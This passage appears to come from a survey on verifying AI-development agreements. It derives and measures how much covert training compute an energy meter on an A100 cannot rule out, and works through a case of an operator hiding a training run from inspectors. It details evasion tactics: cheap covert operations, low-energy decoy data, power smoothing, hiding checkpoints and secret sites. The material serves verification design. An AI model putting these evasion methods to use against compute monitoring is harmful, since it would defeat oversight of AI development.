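Metering the storage would not help against dummy calculations, which keep the GPU's own power draw steady without any storage. The verifier could instead use fast probes at the GPUs, but the experiments with those probes did not include smoothing programs like Meta's.

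## How much hidden computing an energy reading can rule out

Even a power meter that records only a daily total can be useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking that total with a method called power accounting. The verifier calculates how much energy the declared chips should use, compares this with the meter reading, and treats an excess as a sign of undeclared chips.

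The survey estimates that 100,000 H100 GPUs draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 5,000 secret extra GPUs would add 6.5 megawatts, which any meter would register. The hard part is predicting how much the building should draw, and a verifier who can do that only to within 10% could miss 10,000 extra GPUs.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, say satellites reliably find data centers larger than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. But chips hidden inside a declared data center don't need a building of their own, so satellites don't help find them.

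According to the survey, power accounting is difficult when a data center mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. New chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as those made a year earlier, so a chip two years newer does about 2.6 times as much on the same power. An operator could secretly replace old chips with new ones without changing the data center's total power use. It could also run its declared chips below full load and use the spare power to run undeclared ones. Power accounting therefore works best as a cross-check on chip counts and gate records.

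### From energy to operations

Even if the chip count is right, the verifier can't work out how much computing the declared chips did by dividing the energy reading by a fixed amount of energy per operation (a single multiplication or addition), because operations don't all use the same energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the team that simulated a building's power meter, explains why this method fails and calculates how much covert compute could escape notice.

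At any moment, the power a chip draws is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

Here *r* is the energy per operation, *F* is the number of operations per second, and *P*₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws even when computing nothing. The meter measures only *P*. If 200 watts go into computing, the chip could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

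The operator has a lot of control over *r*, because a chip uses most of its computing energy when its transistors switch, and how much they switch depends on the work. To measure how much *r* can vary, the team ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 in 60 versions, combining five number formats, two memory arrangements and six patterns of data. Every version took about 17 billion operations, but the energy used ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

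Number format made the biggest difference, a factor of 13.5. Numbers with more bits need wider circuits, so an operation on 32-bit numbers switches far more transistors than one on 8-bit numbers.

**Data values** made a difference of 1.88. Few of a chip's bits change between operations if it keeps multiplying zeros, while alternating between opposite patterns of ones and zeros flips them all. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that such bit flips are why random numbers raise a GPU's power draw. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also found in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that changing the data's values, but not its shape or size, could notably change the draw.

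At a fixed voltage, a faster **clock speed** doesn't change the energy per operation, because the chip draws more power but finishes sooner. But a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Raising the voltage from 10% below normal to 10% above would multiply the energy per operation by about 1.5. The team estimated this factor from chip physics because it could not set the clock speed on its computing cluster.

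Memory location changed the result by a factor of only 1.04, because a large matrix multiplication does many operations on each number it fetches. Work that spends more of its time fetching data would probably vary more.

### Deriving the limit

The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran. A meter can't confirm that the work ran, so the verifier would need another method, such as re-running samples of it.

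Over a given period, the energy divides into three parts:

*E* = *dD* + *cX* + *O*

*D* is the number of declared operations and *X* is the number of covert ones. The average energy per operation is *d* for declared work and *c* for covert work, and *O* is the overhead energy. The verifier knows *E* and *D*, but knows *d* and *O* only to within a range.

Honest work could use as much as *d*ₘₐₓ*D* + *O*ₘₐₓ, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that amount. A dishonest operator therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the energy it saves on covert work. It can hide the most if the covert operations are also as cheap as possible:

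*X* ≤ [(*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)] / *c*ₘᵢₙ

It helps to express this as a share of *M*, the number of operations the machine could do in the period if it ran declared work at its full rated speed. If *h* = *D*/*M* is the share that declared work takes up, the energy limit becomes

*X*/*M* ≤ *sh* + *b*

where *s* = (*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ)/*c*ₘᵢₙ and *b* = (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)/(*c*ₘᵢₙ*M*). The more declared work there is, and the less certain its cost, the more energy the operator can divert.

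Covert work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the period, leaving at most 1 − *h*. If the chip runs the covert number format *γ* times as fast as the declared one, then

*X*/*M* ≤ *γ*(1 − *h*)

Covert work has to satisfy both limits, so the most the operator could hide, written *β*, is the smaller of the two:

*β* = min[*sh* + *b*, *γ*(1 − *h*)]

As declared work increases, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. The operator can hide the most where they cross:

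*β*\* = *γ*(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *γ*)

### The result for an A100

In the paper's main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers and the covert work uses 8-bit integers. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit format and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so *γ* = 2.

The declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the data. To measure the energy used by covert work, the team added varying amounts of it to a fixed ten-second test and recorded how much the total energy rose. This method counts only the extra energy, because the chip would have drawn its idle power anyway. The least energy-intensive covert operations, multiplications of 8-bit zeros, used about 0.51 picojoules each, so *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14.

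To find the overhead, the team measured the power draw of an idle card in several states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens this gap to 41.2 watts, which gives *b* = 0.26.

With these values, *β*\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out covert work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs the covert format twice as fast.

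Over ten seconds, the chip's declared capacity is 3.12 quadrillion operations. The worst case is when declared work takes up 42% of this, or 1.31 quadrillion. The operator could do that work with about 1,430 fewer joules than an honest operator might plausibly use, and could save another 412 joules on overhead. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 1,843 joules would power about 3.6 quadrillion covert operations, which the chip could complete in the remaining 5.8 seconds.

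Much less computing could be hidden when the chip is declared idle or very busy. If declared work took up 90% of capacity, there would be time to hide only 20%. If the operator declared the chip idle, the only remaining uncertainty would be about overhead, which would be enough to hide 26%.

Even that 26% overstates how much computing the operator could hide, because the card's idle reading stayed high only briefly after heavy work. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts, several times its idle power. A meter on each chip would therefore make it hard to pass off a busy chip as idle, which traffic records alone can't prevent.

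### Testing whether an operator could cheat

The formula assumes that an operator can minimize the energy used by declared work, overhead and covert work all at once. There may be no real schedule that does this, so the team tried to build schedules that would pass the energy test.

Each test paired an honest run with a cheating run. The honest run did a set number of 16-bit multiplications on data that takes more energy to multiply, then sat idle until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run did the same number of declared multiplications on data that takes less energy, and used the energy it saved for covert 8-bit work. The cheating run passed if its energy use stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

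Every cheating run passed. When declared work took up 10% of the chip's capacity, the cheating run used another 19% for hidden work. The hidden share rose to 29% when declared work took up 15%, and to 41% when it took up 21.6%. In the 10% test, the average energy of the honest and cheating runs differed by only 0.9%, even though the cheating run did about 35,000 extra matrix multiplications.

Under the team's assumptions, the most an operator could hide on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times its declared capacity. The range is this wide partly because the formula uses the manufacturer's rated speeds, which the test programs did not reach. With the speeds the team measured, the formula gives 0.91 times.

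These tests do not show that anyone could train a model this way. The covert operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about as little as multiplying zeros, while the team measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation for a real language model. At that rate, the energy saved in the best test would have powered covert operations at only about 9% of capacity instead of 41%.

The operator would also need to declare work whose data takes little energy to process. In the team's measurements, random numbers resembling those in a real model used about as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern. An operator running a genuine chatbot would therefore save little energy on its data, and might have to declare decoy work full of zeros. Re-running a random sample of the declared work could expose the decoy. Lowering the voltage would be a subtler way to save energy, but the team couldn't test it.

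### What would lower the limit

A verifier could rule out more covert work if it knew more about the chip or could safely assume more about the operator. The team calculated the effect of several such steps, each building on the ones above it.

| Most hidden work, as a share of declared capacity | What the verifier must know or assume | Is this possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | The total energy and the number format of the declared work | Partly: ways to check the format are still under development |
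| 0.34 | The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | No: there is no usable way to confirm the clock speed |
| 0.071 | Covert work costs at least as much as the language-model calculations the team measured | The verifier can assume this but not confirm it |
| 0.059 | The chip was never in its cold, unused state | Reasonable if the chip was busy throughout |

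The verifier could find out how much energy the declared work should have used by re-running it, because the new run would use the same data. Some uncertainty would remain, since the verifier's chips differ slightly from the operator's. Three more A100s gave results within 2% to 3% of the first one's. The team allowed for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives the limit of 0.34. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between different manufacturers' chips, the limit would be about 0.54.

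This works only if the verifier knows the clock speed. Otherwise the operator could have used a lower voltage than the verifier did, and the limit would remain at about 1. The team suggests three solutions, none of which is ready for use: chips could report their own clock speed in a way the operator can't fake, the data center could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's signal.

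**Assuming that the covert work is useful** makes the largest proportional difference, because each hidden operation then needs about five times as much energy. The figure of 2.53 picojoules comes from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, processing real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. A second version of the test gave a minimum of 3.16 picojoules. Using 2.53 in the formula, without re-running any declared work, lowers the limit from 1.16 to about 0.40, which is nearly as low as re-running gets it.

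Assuming a minimum energy for useful work is sensible, because multiplying zeros does not train a model. But two measurements on one old model do not establish what that minimum is. An operator that knew the assumed figure could look for a way to train using less energy.

Ruling out the cold state lowers the limit only slightly, to 0.059. Most of what remains comes from uncertainty about overhead, and the limit would fall to 0.030 if the verifier could measure overhead directly.

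The team also considered a verifier who knows that the covert work uses 16-bit numbers. This knowledge would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running. Assuming 16-bit numbers is fair on an A100, because the team considers 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. The assumption is weaker on newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains models in such a format on NVIDIA's B300.

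These differences could decide whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose a covert run needs 90 days on a group of chips at full rated speed, and the limit for one chip holds for all of them. With a limit of 1.16, the operator would not have to slow down to hide the run from energy readings. At 0.34 the run would take about 265 days, and at 0.059 more than four years. To finish in 90 days at 0.059, the operator would need 17 times as many chips.

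### How much ran and what kind ran

This weak limit is compatible with the good results for detecting training from its rhythm, because the two methods measure different things. If an operator replaces a chatbot service with a training run that uses the same total energy, the energy reading doesn't change. A rhythm detector can detect the switch, but it can't measure how many operations each training step contains.

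An agreement that limits the size of training runs needs answers to both questions. The rhythm could show that a run is under way and how long it lasts, and the chip count would limit how large it could be. Energy readings might narrow the estimate, but on current evidence not enough to show whether a run is just over or just under the limit.

Combining the total energy reading with the pattern of power use over time may work better than using either alone. The formula uses only the total and assumes the operator can freely vary the energy per operation from moment to moment. But real chips have limits on how fast their power can change, and their clocks respond to load in characteristic ways. A verifier that modelled this behavior could probably learn more from a detailed recording than from its total. Some disguises would also interfere with each other. Filling the dips in a training run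 with dummy calculations hides its rhythm but uses energy that the operator must save to hide the amount of computing. The team leaves this combined analysis to future work.

### How far the A100 result applies

All the measurements come from the A100, a GPU introduced in 2020, and newer chips could give the operator more room. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,930 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit ones, which would raise *γ* to 4. The limit would then rise from 1.16 to 1.56 if the A100's other figures stayed the same, but they would not, because energy use and idle power differ between chips. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 46 watts for an 8-bit test on another Blackwell chip and less than 17 watts for a 4-bit one, so the number format affects power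 there too.

Another limitation is that the clock speed stayed within 3% of the same value during the main measurements, while a real operator could change it much more. That would widen the range of energy that declared work could use and might reduce the energy that covert work needs, so even 1.16 may be too low for an A100 whose clock the operator controls.

The amount of declared work may also be less certain than the formula assumes. During training, chips routinely repeat calculations to avoid storing the results in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. In one test by Tao and colleagues, repeating the calculations for every layer cut the memory used for intermediate results by nearly two-thirds and slowed training by about a fifth. A dishonest operator could blame repeated calculations for the energy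 its covert work used, unless the verifier could check how many the declared run needed.

The energy readings came from the A100's own counter. A verifier's meter outside the chip would also record losses in the power supply and perhaps the energy used for cooling, both of which vary. If this variation added 50 watts of uncertainty per GPU, the lowest limit would roughly double, from 0.059 to 0.12.

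Nobody has worked out the limit for a whole building. Multiplying the result for one chip by the number of chips would not be enough, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. It could keep some chips fully busy and leave others at the level where they can hide the most, and a meter that records only the total would not show how the work was divided.

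## A worked case of a run that stops whenever inspectors arrive

Nobody has tested seals, cameras, meters, probes and taps together at one site, but an invented case with assumed numbers can show how they might combine. Suppose an operator declares a data center with 100,000 H100 GPUs and says they all run a chatbot. Inspectors visit for two days in every thirty. The chatbot needs only 80,000 of the GPUs, and the operator uses the other 20,000 for a forbidden training run that needs 90 days of computing. The evening before each visit, the operator saves a checkpoint, stops the run and moves the 20,000 GPUs to the chatbot.

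The run starts on day 1, just after inspectors leave. They return on days 29–30, 59–60 and 89–90. By the time the run finishes on day 96, they have spent six days in the building and seen only a chatbot running.

### Adding the instruments one at a time

The verifier seals the spare chips, unused ports and meter housings, and puts cameras in the aisles and at the gates. On day 29 inspectors find the seals intact, and the footage shows only technicians making repairs. This is good evidence that the building still holds 100,000 GPUs and that nobody has added a cable. But the operator started the run remotely, so seals and cameras alone would never reveal it, no matter how quickly the verifier received the footage.

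**Building power meters.** This case assumes that the site has as many switchboards per GPU as Meta's, and so would need 72 meters, and that the covert run would fill about 14 switchboards. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. At those rates, it would flag about 7,700 of the 8,064 five-minute windows in 28 days at each of the 14 switchboards, and about 80 at each of the others.

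The operator could disguise the run by varying the work in each step. On a small model, the most effective version needed 93% more computing. At that rate, the run would finish on about day 186, after six visits instead of three. In simulations, the meters still detected 87% of such runs within a day. A power-smoothing program like Meta's might hide the rhythm with much less overhead, but nobody has tested one against the tracker. Checking the energy total would add little, because *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculated from measurements on an A100 that this check may fail to rule out covert work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity.

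With a probe on every GPU, the signature check should raise an alarm seconds after the run starts. On a single H200, Kimpson measured a median delay of 3.0 seconds and caught all 188 hidden episodes. Dummy calculations that smooth the power draw might also set off the alarm, because they are not declared work either, but nobody has tested this. The check could still miss a disguise that nobody has tried against it, such as diluted LoRA.

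Stopping for visits makes it harder for the operator to defeat the signature check. Inspectors record the check's reference while they are in the building, so the operator could corrupt it only by training during a visit, which it stops the run to avoid. Inspectors would still need to watch closely, since 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings was enough to hide one run in Kimpson's experiment (measured).

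A **network tap** on the outside link records nothing of the training, because the GPUs exchange their results inside the building. But the operator has to keep the checkpoint somewhere during each visit. If it stays on a disk in the building, inspectors could find it or have the disks wiped. If the operator sends it out on day 28 and brings it back on day 31, at least 810 gigabytes cross the tap each way (calculated for a model the size of Llama 3.1), and the verifier has hashes of all that traffic.

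If the verifier asks for the data behind those hashes only during visits, it gets its first evidence on day 29. The tap would miss a checkpoint saved to a well-hidden disk. Taps between groups of GPUs would also record the exchanges in every training step, but they would cost more.

### Why stopping fails against a continuous record

Stopping the run hides it from inspectors because they observe only two days in thirty and the operator knows which two. A meter that runs for the other 28 days records every hour of the training. Stopping removes nothing from that record and adds a clue, because the training's rhythm disappears the evening before each visit and returns after the inspectors leave. By day 96 this has happened three times. An operator would have little reason to schedule an innocent load around the inspections.

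The meter doesn't have to record all the time. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring either so often that slowing down before each measurement would be impractical, or at random times. Suppose a meter records 12 random five-minute windows in each 28-day gap, one hour in total, and the tracker never misses training. To have an even chance of avoiding all 12 windows, the operator could train for only about 6% of the gap. The 90-day run would then take more than four years, and the operator would have to take the same risk in every gap. Random recording works only if the operator can't tell when the meter is recording.

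### From a reading to a response

A record helps the verifier stop the run only if someone acts on it in time. The delay is the time it takes for the instrument to detect the training, the data to reach the verifier, someone to review them, and the parties to respond. The table assumes two days for review and seven for a response.

| Arrangement | Sensing | Delivery (assumed) | Total with review and response |
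|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, with inspectors collecting the record | 3 seconds (measured) | 28 days | 37 days |
| Probe, with a daily transmission | 3 seconds (measured) | Up to 1 day | 10 days |
| Building meter, with a daily transmission | 6 hours (simulated) | Up to 1 day | About 10 days |
| Probe, with an immediate alarm | 3 seconds (measured) | Seconds | 9 days |

Even if a sensor takes a reading every three seconds, the verifier can go nearly a month without seeing the data if inspectors collect it only once a month. Allowing for the two-day stop, the run would be 39% complete on day 37, and a run that needed only 30 days of computing would already have finished.

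The six hours for the building meter is how long the simulated test needed to catch three-quarters of the runs with the most effective disguise. Sending data daily instead of collecting it monthly saves 27 days, far more than the quarter of a day saved by replacing the building meter with a three-second probe. Daily transmission has a precedent in a trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, where the IAEA downloaded camera images and seal data once a day, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

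Once the data arrive quickly, most of the remaining delay comes from people. Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations N times faster usually costs about N times as much. They doubt that saving a few hours matters if requests for clarification and political deliberation take days. In this case, settling the response procedure in advance would probably save more time than buying faster sensors.

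The IAEA's deadlines for detecting diverted material could be a model. According to the agency's glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the other parts of a weapon. A verifier of AI training could likewise assume that the operator has its data and code ready and needs only computing time. But a deadline as long as the run would come too late to stop it, so all four parts of the delay would have to fit well inside the 90 days.

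### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

In a test on one GPU, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 100,000 independent probes raised alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Assuming each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the verifier would need about 1,900 reviewers on duty at all times.

A rate based on a single alarm is extremely uncertain. If false alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate per GPU of between one every two weeks and one every hour and a half (the usual 95% range), or about 290 to 63,000 an hour across the site. The one alarm also came while the GPU was idle, whereas GPUs at a busy chatbot site would spend much of their time generating answers. For that work, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour per GPU, or 630,000 across the site. The figure of 11,000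 therefore shows the scale of the problem but should not be read as a forecast.

**A stricter threshold** would reduce false alerts but could also miss real problems. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which covers faults in data centers in space, considers 100,000 sensor channels checked once a second, or 8.64 billion checks a day. To limit false alerts to one every ten days, only about one in 86 billion checks could raise one. A threshold that strict can hide slowly developing faults, so the paper recommends combining evidence from several levels instead. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar trade-off in software that watches for changes in machine-learning data. A standard correction for repeated tests reduced false alarms but also made real changes harder to detect. In Kimpson's experiment, the best-hidden training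 scored only slightly above the threshold, so even a small increase could let it go undetected.

**Pooling the probes** looks more promising. The verifier could ignore single alarms and count how many GPUs are in alarm at once. Kimpson's measurements put an idle GPU in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time, taking the top of the 95% range. At that rate, about 100 of the site's GPUs would be in false alarm at any moment, while the covert run would put up to 20,000 in alarm together. The verifier could wait to investigate until the count passed 1,000.

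Pooling cancels independent errors but not shared ones. A software update could make every GPU differ from its reference at once. Even without an update, the signature check was measured flagging 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. If warm weather or a new version of the chatbot caused a shift like this across the whole site, thousands of GPUs might go into alarm together. The operator would need to announce updates in advance, and inspectors would need reference recordings from many days.

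Sampling a subset of GPUs would reduce both the alarms and the cost. With probes on 300 randomly chosen GPUs (an assumed number), a rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would produce 34 an hour across the site. The covert run would include about 60 of the 300, still far more than would be in alarm together by chance. But the operator can see which cables have probes and keep the run away from them. The verifier could hide the choice by fitting identical sealed housings everywhere and leaving most of them empty. It could also put a working probe on every GPU and wait until after each gap to choose which 300 records to review, which would save reviewers' time but not equipment.

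Relying on the building meters first would cut alarms much further. In theory, the combined test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has less than a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm at one meter, so the chance of any false alarm across 72 meters would be at most about 7%. When a meter did raise an alarm, reviewers would check the probe records only for the roughly 1,400 GPUs behind that switchboard, and only for the hours in question.

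A run hidden from the meter would never prompt anyone to look at the probes. If power smoothing defeats the tracker, the probes could be in alarm for 28 days without anyone reading them. The best of these options seems to be to use the meters as the first check and also read a random sample of probe records every month, whatever the meters show.

### When an instrument goes dark

An operator that can't train unnoticed while the instruments are working might try to train while they are off. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a text on nuclear safeguards equipment, says a device must work without failure for the whole time inspectors are away, for example three months. Expecting that of 100,000 probes is unrealistic, because about 27 would fail every day if each failed once in ten years (an assumed rate).

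The operator could hide a few deliberate failures among the real ones, but not the 20,000 it needs. Disabling the 14 switchboard meters would be just as conspicuous, because at the same assumed failure rate only one of the site's 72 meters would fail about every seven weeks. Cankaya points out that an operator that disabled a network tap would also have to forge plausible hashes, or the verifier would notice that they had stopped arriving.

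A broken data link is less serious than a broken recorder. In 2022 the link that carried IAEA data from the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in Ukraine was down from 30 May to 12 June. The cameras kept recording, and the agency downloaded the images afterwards to check that it had lost nothing, according to Modern Power Systems. But if a power meter stops recording, nobody can recover the missing readings.

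An agreement could handle such gaps in the record by counting every unrecorded hour as an hour of training and limiting the total. Assuming a limit of 12 hours in each 28-day period between inspections, an operator that trained only during outages would need nearly 15 years to complete a 90-day run. Exceeding the limit would break the agreement whatever the cause, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove that someone had cut a cable on purpose, and an honest operator would have a reason to keep spare meters ready. The rule wouldn't help if a state openly ended the monitoring, as Iran did when it had cameras removed in 2022.

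### A fault or a violation

Some alarms will remain ambiguous. A network record might fail its check because of cheating, a random error in a memory chip or a mistake in the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that the system deters less if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical.

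Known fault rates limit how often an operator can plausibly blame a fault. Baker and colleagues cite studies that measured up to 1 and up to 30 random memory errors per billion device-hours. Counting each GPU as one device, this site would accumulate a billion hours in about 14 months and should have at most about 30 such errors in that time. An operator that blamed one every day would soon lose credibility.

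Baker's team lists possible responses to ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity. In this case they might go as follows:

1. The verifier asks the operator what was running behind the 14 switchboards. A permanent joint commission of experts could handle such questions, as studies of arms control recommend.
2. The verifier concentrates on those GPUs, checking more of their records and interviewing more of the staff who work on them.
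3. The parties allow more intrusive checks. The tests release more detailed results, and more people examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with inspectors who read its code.
4. The operator switches off some or all of the GPUs while the investigation continues, which could be very expensive.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that an operator cannot build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

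A short-notice visit could come early in this process. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities, which it puts at 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. Such a visit would achieve little here by itself, because the operator can switch to the chatbot before inspectors reach the server hall. A running meter would record the switch, and inspectors could use that record as evidence.

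Suppose the verifier announces a visit at 14:00 on day 12 and the rhythm disappears at 14:06. Assume an innocent load stops once a day at a random time. It would have a 0.7% chance of stopping in the ten minutes after the announcement, and about a one in three million chance of doing so after three announcements in a row. An honest operator might also change its workload before visitors arrive, perhaps to protect a customer's data, so the agreement should require operators to leave their workloads running when the verifier announces a visit.

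### Whether cheating would pay

Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If being caught costs twice as much as the operator would gain (assumed), *p* has to exceed 50%.

An alarm does little to deter an operator that can pass the violation off as a fault. The meters in the simulation caught 87% of runs with the most effective disguise within a day, which seems easily enough to deter cheating if the other parties attribute every alarm to cheating. But suppose they did so for only half of the alarms. Then *p* would fall to about 44%, and the operator would gain by cheating. Better procedures for investigating alarms could therefore deter cheating as much as better sensors.

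Catching the operator sooner also reduces what it gains from the violation. On day 10 its model is about a tenth of the way through training, but by day 97 it has a finished model that it can copy and hide, so a penalty may no longer undo the violation.

Nobody can measure *C* or *G* in advance. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from the model might value that advantage above any penalty other states could impose. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would be enough to deter a violation.

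### Sites that nobody has declared

Instruments at declared sites can't monitor undeclared ones. If the meters made training too risky in the declared building, the operator could put 20,000 GPUs in a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, so those GPUs would draw about 20 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the building if nobody tried to hide it. They conclude that with active concealment, the verifier cannot rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

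Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, about 50 times as many as the covert run needs. Without a way to find hidden facilities, they write, an agreement monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show".

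The operator could also split the run among several small secret sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that illicitly training a Llama 3.1-scale model this way would cost roughly $441 million under the limits Scher and colleagues proposed, and suggests looking for the purchases and payments. Finding one site could expose the others. But with some training methods, the run continues when a site drops out, so the paper recommends coordinating the inspections.
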